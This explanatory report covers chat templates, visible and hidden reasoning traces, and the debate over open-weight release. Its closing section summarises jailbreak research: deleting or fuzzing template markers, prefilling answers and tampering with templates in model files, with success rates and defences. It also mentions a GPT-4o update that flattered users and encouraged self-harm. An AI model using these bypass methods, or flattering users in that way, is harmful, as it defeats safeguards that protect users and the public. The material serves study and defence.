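# Open-weight and API-served reasoning models: the security effects of public chat templates and visible reasoning

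## How reasoning models are served, and what outsiders can see or change

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers the user. In this working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. This improves results on mathematics, programming and long multi-step tasks, and the leading models of late 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all reason this way.

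Reasoning models reach the public by two routes. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters ("weights"), which determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machine. An API-served model stays on a provider's machines, and customers send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Someone who has the weights can read the reasoning, rewrite the formatting around the conversation, choose the first words of the answer and edit the model itself. An API customer can see and change only what the provider allows. Access is useful to researchers and ordinary developers but also to attackers, so people in the field disagree about how much of it to give.

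### From a conversation to one string

A language model receives a conversation as a sequence of tokens. As a first step, a tokenizer cuts the text into words, fragments of words and single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each piece a number (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025, *MetaBreak*). In an example from OpenAI's (2025) formatting guide for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight reasoning models, the text "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens, in which the digit 2 is number 17 both times and the full stop is number 13.

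From those numbers the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. That loop is next-token generation, and everything a reasoning model produces comes out of it, the working as much as the answer. If s is the string so far, r the reasoning trace and a the answer, then

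P(r, a | s) = P(r | s) × P(a | s, r).

The answer depends on s and on the trace r, so anyone who can alter either one can change the probability of every possible answer without changing the model's weights.

A language model learns to hold a conversation through further training on dialogues in a fixed format. The chat template is the program that produces this format. It takes a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant and so on) and some content, and returns the single string of text and markers that the developer trained the model to read. The markers are special tokens, reserved entries in the vocabulary that show where a message begins, who is speaking, or where the reasoning ends. The tokenizer treats each one as an indivisible unit. The format is necessary because a language model has "no native understanding of conversational roles" (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026,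 *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). It also has to match the model's training. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. They use different markers, and either model would perform drastically worse with the other's.

OpenAI's guide shows how the gpt-oss template formats a short conversation in which a user asks "What is 2 + 2?". The template writes an opening marker, the word "user", a marker separating this header from the text, the question, and a closing marker. It then writes another opening marker and the word "assistant", leaving that header unfinished to prompt a reply. Hugging Face warns that without such a cue, a model may continue the user's question instead of answering it.

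The model continues from "assistant". It first generates a channel marker and the word "analysis", which label the text that follows as reasoning. It then generates the reasoning, which notes that the user has asked a simple arithmetic question and that it should provide the answer. It closes that message, opens a second one as the assistant, labels it "final", writes "2 + 2 = 4." and ends with a special token that means it has finished. The serving software stops generation at this token and sorts the text by its labels. Only the labels separate the private reasoning from the public answer in this single stream, so software that ignored them would print both.

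Now the user asks "What about 9 / 2?". The model keeps no memory of the first exchange, so the template rebuilds the whole string: the first question, the first answer, the second question, and another unfinished assistant header. This time, the template replaces the "finished" token after the first answer with an ordinary end-of-message marker and drops the first round of reasoning. (If the model had called an outside tool while reasoning, OpenAI says to keep the trace, since the model has to pick up where it left off.) Everything in the new string except the two questions and the first answer comes from the template.

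Reasoning models now differ in whether they keep reasoning from earlier turns. Like gpt-oss, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* ignores it unless the conversation uses tools. Newer Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family keep it in the prompt string by default.

In a real deployment, a gpt-oss prompt begins with a system message that gives the model's identity, the current date and the desired reasoning effort, followed by a developer message with the application builder's instructions. The effort setting is a line of plain text that gives the level as low, medium or high. OpenAI trained the models to prioritize instructions from the system message first, then the developer, then the user, and finally text returned by tools. But this ranking is only learned behavior. Ordinary software can keep commands and data in separate places. Here, the developer's rules, the user's question and a fetched web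 page all arrive in the same stream of tokens, and only the markers and the model's training separate them.

### Refusal training and guardrails

After its first round of training, on huge amounts of text, a model will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it to decline dangerous requests. The two standard methods, according to Zhu and colleagues, are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from written examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's judgements of its own replies. Both methods change the model's weights so that, after a harmful request in the usual format, the tokens that begin a refusal become much more likely than those that begin an answer. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that makes the model help anyway.

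This training does not cover all of the output equally. OpenAI warns that it did not hold gpt-oss's reasoning to the same safety standards as its final answers, and that the reasoning may contain harmful content even when the answer does not.

Many services add guardrails, which are filters or classifiers outside the model that check requests, reasoning or answers. Llama Guard 3, for example, is a separate language model that Meta fine-tuned to label inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. AWS's page for an Anthropic model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists classifiers that block certain cybersecurity and life sciences content. Anyone who copies a model's weights also gets the effects of its refusal training, but a guardrail works only where someone runs it alongside the model.

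### Four ways to reach a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell **API access with hidden or summarised reasoning**. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an empty reasoning field by default, but developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra, though it charges for them, and it supplies summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement. All three companies also give the client an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with the next request.

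Users of these services supply messages, and the provider's private template formats them for the model. Some models also let users prefill the answer, which means writing its first words and having the model continue from them. Anthropic rejects prefill requests for Claude 4.6 and later models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found in July 2026 that two older Claude models and every Gemini model tested still accepted them.

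**An API with readable reasoning.** DeepSeek returns the full reasoning trace of its V4 models as ordinary text, in a field beside the answer. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* also documents a trial feature that lets the caller write the start of the answer and the reasoning before it. Otherwise, this is a normal commercial service in which the company runs the model and customers cannot access its internals.

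**An open-weight model on a third-party host.** Large models need expensive hardware, so many people who use open-weight models rent access from a hosting company. Google Cloud hosts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and returns its reasoning in plain text. One sample response contains the model's reasoning that nothing in the request is disallowed, followed by its introduction of itself. Hosts often give callers some control over the chat template. Google Cloud lets them turn reasoning on or off for GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, and NVIDIA accepts template settings for thinking and effort on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Huawei Cloud lets callers write the start of the model's answer.

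Hosts also write their own serving software, so the same weights can behave differently from one host to another. This was a concern when gpt-oss launched, so *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) gave developers a way to test any provider's version.

Outsiders can include both developers who call the host and members of the public who use the developers' products. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI asks hosts to return the raw trace to developers unless they opt out. It asks developers to show end users a filtered summary instead of the raw trace, which may contain harmful material or repeat the application's confidential instructions. OpenAI cannot enforce these recommendations on people who already hold the weights.

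**When users run the weights themselves**, on a laptop or a rented server, they control the software. The chat template comes with the download, and Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains how to write a new one. Users can start the model's reasoning or answer with any words they choose, read every token as it appears, and retrain the model. No guardrail runs unless they install one.

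The table shows who controls what. Token probabilities (fourth row) are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token before the software picks one. They show how close the model came to writing something else.

| | API, reasoning hidden or summarised | API, reasoning readable | Open weights on a third-party host | Weights run at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Provider, who keeps it private | Provider; the text is public if the weights are | Host; the text is public, and callers may get a few switches | User |
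| Start of the answer | Usually the provider; some models accept the user's words | Provider, who may offer it as a feature (DeepSeek does) | Host, who may offer it as a feature | User |
| Reasoning trace | Provider; user gets a summary or nothing, plus an encrypted copy | User reads all of it | Caller usually reads all of it; end users may not | User reads and can rewrite all of it |
| Token probabilities | Provider decides whether to return any | Provider decides whether to return any | Host decides whether to return any | User sees all of them |
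| Weights | Provider only | Provider runs its copy; others may be able to download their own | Host runs its copy; anyone can download their own | User, who can alter them |
| Guardrails | Provider | Provider | Host, if it runs any | User, if they want any |

Providers' policies on returning probabilities vary more than the table row shows, and they can change at any time. New API's *deepseek reasoning chat*, a third party's reference for an older DeepSeek model, reports that a request for probabilities produced an error even though the service returned the whole trace. Providers also restrict related settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on its current models, and DeepSeek accepts the setting in thinking mode, but it has no effect. Users who run a model on their own hardware can set the temperature freely.

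### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much of the system they can observe. An attacker with black-box access (the table's first column) sees only inputs and outputs. One with gray-box access also knows some of the internals, which for chat models most often means the template. One with white-box access (the last column) has the weights and can inspect every step of the computation.

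The middle two columns usually amount to gray-box access because the developer published the chat template with the weights. A readable trace alone does not provide gray-box access. If a provider returned complete traces from a model with a secret template, its customers would have far more output to study but still only black-box access. Returning token probabilities would not change this either.

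Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who abuses special tokens to get past refusals. They expect the method to work best against open-weight models on remote hosts, where the attacker knows the chat template. They rule out chat services that run on proprietary models because the attacker does not know which markers to imitate. Proprietary APIs fall in between, since the customer never sees the template but submits the list of messages that goes through it, and so has some control over how the markers are arranged.

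These three levels describe a person's access to a particular copy of a model, so the same model can be open to several levels of access at once. For example, a customer of NVIDIA's service has gray-box access to the copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash on NVIDIA's machines, but can also download the weights and have white-box access to a second copy. An attacker can therefore develop a method on the downloaded copy, where they can inspect all the internals and no one keeps logs, and then try it on the hosted copy. The host's guardrails are the main thing the attacker can't test against beforehand. An attacker can't do this with Claude Fable 5.1 because Anthropic has not published the weights. Customers who use it through Amazon's cloud learn no more about its internals than Anthropic's own customers do.

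### Who publishes what in late 2026

Developers of the strongest models generally hide the models' reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped returning it in plain text because they feared that competitors would train on it and that it would reveal harmful information or how the safeguards work. The companies' documentation still describes the same policy for the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, in *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its guide). None of these models has public weights.

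Two of the three companies nevertheless release the weights of other models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with a full description of its template and a readable trace, and said at the time that its own hosted models would not offer raw reasoning. Google keeps Gemini closed but releases the weights of a smaller family, Gemma, whose reasoning versions have a readable trace. Anthropic, the third, has released no Claude weights.

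Chinese developers publish more of their best models. DeepSeek releases V4's weights and chat template, and also shows the model's reasoning to paying customers. The weights of Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and many of Alibaba's Qwen models are also available, so any host can serve them.

Once a model's weights are public, most of the copies people run don't come directly from the developer. Developers tend to release full-size files, and volunteers compress them to fit on smaller machines, usually in a format called GGUF that packs the weights and the chat template into one file. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates. Most of these templates are small programs with loops and conditions, and they run on every request, so a tampered one can add instructions that the user never sees.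 Nobody independently checks that the template in a repackaged file is the one the developer wrote.

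## Three views on releasing weights and showing reasoning

The debate over open weights, which had mostly occupied researchers, entered American politics in July 2026. News outlets reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese AI models. Four days later, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained where he agreed and disagreed with the letter.

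Those two documents contain most of the arguments about weights. The argument about reasoning traces has taken place at the same time, in security reports from the companies that hide them and complaints from developers who pay for them. Some model developers want to keep both the weights and the raw reasoning of their strongest models private. Others want both in the open. A third group, many of them academics, want model developers to test each model and decide from the results. The groups overlap, and OpenAI has argued for parts of all three positions. Almost nobody defends a general ban on open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander looked for the leaders of the side opposing the letter and concluded that "nobody's admitted to it".

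### Keeping weights and raw reasoning behind an API

Amodei is concerned that developers lose control of a model when they release its weights, but keep it when they offer the model as a service. In his statement for Anthropic, he wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

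In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not replace the copies people had already downloaded.

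A provider can also see who uses a hosted model and for what. It can check customers' identities, search their requests for signs of misuse and close accounts. OpenAI says its layered defences against cyber misuse include access controls, monitoring and a threat intelligence programme. It says of its approach, "We assume change, and we build so we can adjust quickly". The company grants that no such system can prevent all misuse without severely hindering people who defend computer networks.

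The adjustments can be large. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one cybersecurity evaluation, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider can also retire the more permissive model. If OpenAI had published Sol's weights, anyone who preferred it could have kept using it.

Amodei thinks the power to withdraw a model may matter most in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. If biology has no equally fast remedy, a developer who discovers the danger after publishing the weights will be too late to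 prevent the harm.

The main argument for hiding reasoning is that visible reasoning makes a model easier to copy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes this argument most fully. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its brief is also the closest thing to a joint statement from the three companies that hide their best models' reasoning. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The Forum doesn't object to developers distilling their own models, which they routinely do to make smaller, cheaper versions. It objects to outsiders collecting a competitor's outputs without permission. Reasoning traces are a prime target because they contain the steps the teacher took to reach its answer, which the student can learn to imitate.

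The Forum's safety argument is that such a copy can acquire the teacher's abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". A model learns to program and to refuse from different examples, so someone who collects only traces of successful programming gets a student that programs well but has learned little about when to decline and lacks the teacher's guardrails.

A provider that shows the reasoning and pursues only the copyists has to detect them, which the Forum says is hard because every extraction method it lists also has innocent uses. A student who wants to follow a proof and a company building a training set may both ask for step-by-step working. A provider that withholds the raw trace from everyone doesn't have to tell them apart.

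OpenAI adds a second reason. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) calls the hidden trace "protected reasoning" and warns that extracting it "can reveal information withheld from the final answer". Two months later, the company's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. If OpenAI is right, a provider that shows complete traces is slowly giving away the abilities it keeps its weights private to protect.

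Amodei also sees distillation as a question of national power. He supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation lets Chinese developers partly get around them, because copying a model takes much less computing power than training one from scratch. Anthropic wants the government to act against industrial-scale distillation. Amodei notes that many of the companies involved also release open weights, but considers that far less important than the state backing he believes they have.

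These companies read reasoning traces themselves to catch models that misbehave. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls preserving its ability to monitor reasoning "a core goal of the research program". The companies also answer the complaint that closed models escape outside scrutiny by pointing to the outside testers they invite. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the separate models that monitor for misuse. The institute's staff could also have individual protections switched off to see what each one contributed. OpenAI chose which testers to invite. A researcher who downloads an open model needs no invitation, but gets none of the surrounding safeguards to test.

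### Publishing weights and letting users read the reasoning

The main statement of the opposite case is the open letter of 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first signatories included NVIDIA, Meta, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral, and by 3 August it had more than 270. They concede Amodei's central point that released weights are beyond the developer's control, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think that prohibition is the wrong response and that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promoted the letter in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), writing, "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity." He also said that the world needs closed frontier models.

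The signatories write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas a broad community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards for it. For example, Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights came out in January 2025, with letting independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Such researchers can inspect the model's internal computations, retrain it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, when a commercial provider might have withdrawn it. They may still face legal risks. Casper and colleagues found that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise to leave good-faith testers alone, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

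The letter also appeals to an old idea in security, that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The classic version is the principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Too many people handle a cipher system for its design to stay secret for long. Only the key should have to stay secret, and users should be able to change it easily. Later cryptographers added that a published design earns trust when many experts have tried and failed to break it.

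Kerckhoffs's principle applies well to the chat template. If a model refuses dangerous requests only as long as nobody knows which markers separate the speakers, one leak removes the protection, so the developer would do better to publish the template and fix the model. The principle is harder to apply to weights. A published cipher remains secure because the key is still secret, but someone who downloads a model has the refusal training, the abilities it is supposed to restrain and the means of altering both, so the developer has no key left to withhold. A provider could claim to follow Kerckhoffs by publishing its methods and keeping only its weights private, but weights make a poor key because replacing them can require an expensive new round of training.

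The comparison with open-source software that the signatories rely on has a similar weakness. People who run an open-source web server want its flaws repaired because the flaws put them at risk, but a criminal running a model that will help with a crime wants to keep that flaw. Openness still helps researchers find the problem and build a better next model, but it does much less to remove the old model from use.

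The signatories' strongest practical argument may be that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use. Defenders need them to detect and rehearse attacks, they say, and a provider's refusals can hinder this work. Fortune reported that Astra might mistake someone trying to find and patch a vulnerability for an attacker and refuse to help, and that Hugging Face had already met such refusals. Someone with an open model can switch to a version that doesn't refuse. Amodei doesn't accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

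People also want open weights for practical reasons. In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed that open weights let people use a model without sharing their data with third parties, and let less wealthy organisations take part in AI research. The letter's signatories add that a business can save money by running a small specialised model for routine work and paying for a frontier model only when a problem needs one. They also want customers to avoid depending on a single supplier.

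Amodei values a provider's power to withdraw a dangerous model, but a hospital or foreign ministry that depends on the model has to consider that the provider, or the provider's government, could use that power for other reasons. In June 2026 the AI education company deeplearning.ai published a letter, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, after two weeks in which the US government and Anthropic had both restricted what others could do with frontier models. According to the letter, those two weeks were speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to secure AI "that no one else can terminate".

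The defence of readable reasoning comes mostly from people who use these services. Andrew O'Shei, who works on AI and robotics, objected to OpenAI's tighter protections in November 2026. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that customers should be able to read the reasoning tokens because they pay for them and need them to supervise agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. He admits that a trace is not always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, "a bad process runs longer unnoticed", and an agent with permission to delete files could do more damage in that time.

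OpenAI's own practice supports this complaint to some extent. The company monitors its models' reasoning because it expects to find things there that the answers don't show, and a customer running the same model on its own systems has much the same need. A provider can reply that it monitors the reasoning on everyone's behalf, but it knows less than each customer about what that customer asked its agents to do, and the summaries customers get leave things out.

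Some researchers also doubt that withholding the full trace achieves its purpose. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for a copyist to roughly reconstruct the reasoning. The letter's signatories call distillation a widely used and legitimate technique, and would rather deal with the unlawful kind through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei agrees with them on that.

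Both sides have a commercial interest in their positions. Tom's Hardware pointed out that none of the letter's original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. NVIDIA sells chips to nearly everyone who runs open models. Anthropic sells only closed models, and Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt scathingly criticized its statement in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), charging in the rest of the headline that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Amodei anticipated the suspicion of self-interest and denied wanting protection from competitors. Commercial interest does not fully explain who signed, because Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, both signed within days, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported.

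### Deciding one release at a time

Casper and colleagues argue that no single release policy suits every model. The 22 co-authors include academics, staff of the UK AI Security Institute and a researcher at Hugging Face. They expect a good future to contain both proprietary and open-weight models. Some models, they write, might enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. Others might hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed, and still others might be dangerous either way. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable* (Casper, 2025), Casper said he expected capable open models to keep arriving every few weeks whatever anyone decided about openness in general. He has therefore concentrated on making their release less dangerous.

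To decide whether to release a particular model, a developer needs to know what a determined misuser could do with it. A misuser can retrain the model, so testing it as it ships is not enough. Casper and colleagues therefore ask developers to retrain their own models on harmful material before release, tamper with them in other ways, and measure what the altered models can do.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They reported the results in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025). The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level of concern in both fields. The researchers judged that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models, but would not advance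 the frontier by much. They wrote that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

That decision rests on comparing a release with what people can already do without it, and the difference is called marginal risk. Marginal risk is worth measuring, because withholding a model protects nobody if several freely available models already give the same help. But the AI news site Transformer pointed out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the comparison relies on "a moving target". If ten developers in a row each release a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, every release passes, yet the tenth model is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level, avoids this problem as long as the company doesn't change it. Transformer also objected that OpenAI had applied its own framework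 with no outside oversight.

Another difficulty is that a developer tests a model once, with the methods available then, but the weights stay in circulation for years. Casper and colleagues note that a little retraining and longer reasoning have made some models significantly more capable than advertised. They also point out that nobody can test every way of tampering with a model, because even ordinary retraining involves many choices that affect the outcome. A good result before release is therefore evidence only about the attacks the testers tried.

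So far, few developers have followed this approach in public. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. The reports for six families mentioned some effort to keep harmful material out of the training data. Only the gpt-oss report included tests of what the model could do after tampering, and none described a staged release. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may do more than they report. Still, according to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests, which limits what one careful company can achieve alone.

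Releasing a model in stages would give developers more evidence than laboratory tests do. A company might first let a small group use the model, then offer it to everyone through an API, and publish the weights only after watching what people did. It could reverse every step except the last. But API customers normally can't edit the weights, so the early stages may reveal little about the misuse that open weights would allow. A service that lets customers retrain the model on the company's own machines would better approximate open weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company using such a service for this purpose would typically leave the training data unrestricted, so that it could observe realistic misuse before publishing the weights.

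Casper and colleagues also consider more technical compromises between open and closed release. A company could publish some of a model's layers and keep the others on its servers, so that nobody could run the full model without the company. Generating each word would then require exchanging data with those servers, which is slow, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. Another option is to tie the model to particular secure hardware, which smaller developers might not be able to afford. Or the company could release the model in encrypted form and keep the ability to prepare its inputs, but existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. They expect the hardware and encryption schemes to be useful in niche cases at best.

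*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, supports openness "where risks can be responsibly managed", along with investment in public institutions that can monitor and respond to misuse. On this view, the right time to release a model depends partly on how well prepared people outside the laboratory are. For example, a model that could find flaws in hospital software would be less dangerous to release once hospitals had fixed those flaws.

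Amodei comes close to this position too. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether that risk can be reduced. He departs from OpenAI's 2025 practice in wanting mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and eventually worldwide, with China taking part.

But people who agree that every model should be tested could still want opposite outcomes, depending on the standard for passing. Alexander found Amodei's statement ambiguous for this reason. He wrote in August 2026 that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that as far as he could tell, Amodei had not addressed this in the statement beyond inviting readers to draw the obvious conclusion. Mandatory testing could block nearly every strong open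 release if dangerous abilities alone were enough to fail a model, whereas most might pass if the standard were marginal risk.

### Why views on weights and on reasoning can differ

A person's view on weights does not determine their view on traces. The letter's signatories defend downloadable models at length but never ask providers of closed models to show their reasoning. O'Shei does ask providers to show it, but does not argue for releasing weights. So OpenAI did not contradict the letter it signed in July when it announced stronger protection for its hidden traces in November.

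| Developer | Weights | Reasoning on its own API | July 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None published | Hidden; summaries on request | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | Publishes gpt-oss, keeps its strongest models closed | Hidden; summaries on request | Signed after publication |
| Google | Publishes Gemma, keeps Gemini closed | Hidden; summaries on request | Signed after publication |
| DeepSeek | Publishes V4 | Readable in full | Not among the signatories |

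Publishing a model's weights also exposes its reasoning traces, since anyone who runs the model can read them. A developer can also keep the weights private and still show the reasoning, and Panfilov and colleagues recall that proprietary models once had readable traces.

Releasing weights is irreversible, while a provider that regrets showing its traces can stop at any time and lose only what people have already copied. This gives a cautious developer some reason to share reasoning more freely than weights. A developer that fears distillation most might instead publish the weights of a weaker model and protect the traces of its best one, as OpenAI and Google have both done.

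### The factual questions in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give to privacy or to the independence of smaller countries. Much of the rest turns on questions that experiments and records of real misuse could help to answer:

- Does a secret chat template protect a model? If attackers manage nearly as well without knowing it, providers gain little by hiding it and Kerckhoffs's advice costs nothing to follow.
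- How much easier is it to get past a model's refusals for someone who can write the first words of its answer or its reasoning?
- Can any safeguard survive in a model once an attacker holds the weights? Casper and colleagues hope at best to make its removal slow and expensive, and it matters how expensive.
- What does a complete reasoning trace give away that a summary does not, both to a competitor who wants to copy the model and to an attacker looking for a way around its refusals?
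- Can a provider really keep its models' reasoning hidden from determined customers? And how much do honest customers lose, especially those who supervise agents, when it tries?
- How much harm does an open release make possible beyond what people could already do, and do attackers or defenders gain more from it? The answer for biology may be quite different from the answer for cybersecurity.
- How well do tests before a release predict what people will manage to do with the model afterwards?

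## Does a public chat template help an attacker?

Developers of open-weight models publish their chat templates, while developers of closed models keep theirs private. How much this secrecy protects a closed model depends on how an attacker would use the template. A user who controls the raw text a model receives can depart from the expected format. Someone who can only type a message, or plant text on a web page, can imitate the template's markers to make their words seem to come from another speaker. Someone who redistributes a model file can rewrite the template inside it and harm the people who download it.

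### Departing from the expected format

Developers train a model to refuse within one format, but a user who controls the raw text doesn't have to use it. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens without the template's markers, using AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. A version of Meta's Llama Guard judged the replies. Llama 3 gave no harmful answers with its normal template, but it gave harmful answers to half of the requests when every marker was removed. The rate of harmful answers rose from 6.3% to 76.9% for GPT-3.5 but reached only 12.7% for Llama 2.

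Jiang and colleagues measured the ratio P(a | s′) / P(a | s), where s is the normal string, s′ is the same string without its markers, and a is the opening tokens of a harmful answer. They tested 50 requests, with answers from one to ten tokens long. Removing the markers made the harmful text about 10¹⁰ times more likely. The ratio is this large because the gains multiply across tokens. If each of ten tokens became ten times more likely, the whole sequence would become 10¹⁰ times more likely.

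On some models, replacing the markers with another model's had far less effect than deleting them. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests in OpenAI's ChatML format and 1.5% in the format of Vicuna, an early open chat model. Mistral gave fewer harmful answers in either borrowed format than in its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that refusal training can carry over from one template to another. But GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 77.7% of requests in Vicuna's format, about as many as with no markers, and Vicuna did nearly as badly in ChatML as with none. Secrecy would probably not have stopped the deletion attack, since an attacker can delete the markers without knowing what they were. The attacker does need a service that accepts a raw string. The Gemini and Claude APIs did not, so on those models the team wrote the start of the answer, which is a separate attack. According to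 Zhu and colleagues, most mainstream platforms have since retired the interfaces that accept raw text.

Newer models are also less affected by missing or altered markers. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack on four of them in 2025, it succeeded on 25.6% of requests, slightly less than the 28.0% for asking directly. They suggest this is because these models have had much more training on their own formats.

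But subtler changes still work. *TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program alters valid inputs, keeps the alterations that cause problems and alters those again. The program made small edits to five parts of a template: the system message, the user and assistant messages, the role names, the markers between messages, and the cue for the model to reply. It favoured edits that got past refusals without making the model's answers to ordinary questions worse.

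They ran it for 100 rounds against each of twelve open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The best single template for each model got harmful answers to 90.5% of the AdvBench requests on average. Their headline figure of 98.2% counts a request as a success if any of the five best templates works. Eleven of the twelve models helped with less than 3% of the requests when asked directly. The edited templates lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by only 1.1% on average, whereas deleting Llama 3's template lowered it by 30% and often made the model repeat itself. The attack success rates are approximate because the rule-based judge that scored the replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

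Some of this success has little to do with markers. Shen and colleagues edited five parts of Llama 2's template one at a time. Editing only the role names gave a 27% success rate, and editing only the markers between messages gave 55%. Rewriting the user and assistant messages, which is close to ordinary prompt writing, gave 60%, the highest of the five. Editing all five parts together gave 96%.

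People who can edit a template this freely are usually running the model on their own machines, where they can also retrain it, so the attack adds little to what they could already do. The study is more useful as evidence about refusal training, because it shows that these models' refusals depend heavily on formatting that has nothing to do with whether a request is harmful.

Jiang and colleagues tried three defences on Vicuna, which had been the easiest model to attack. The percentages are the share of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful. MT-Bench tests conversational ability and is scored out of 10.

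| Defence on Vicuna | All markers removed | ChatML markers instead | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 37.9% | 6.28 |
| A system message reminding the model to be responsible | 16.3% | 2.7% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding, which makes unsafe words less likely during generation | 55.0% | 3.3% | 5.93 |
| Retraining on examples of the attacks, 5 passes | 2.6% | 33.3% | 6.15 |
| Retraining on examples of the attacks, 20 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.02 |

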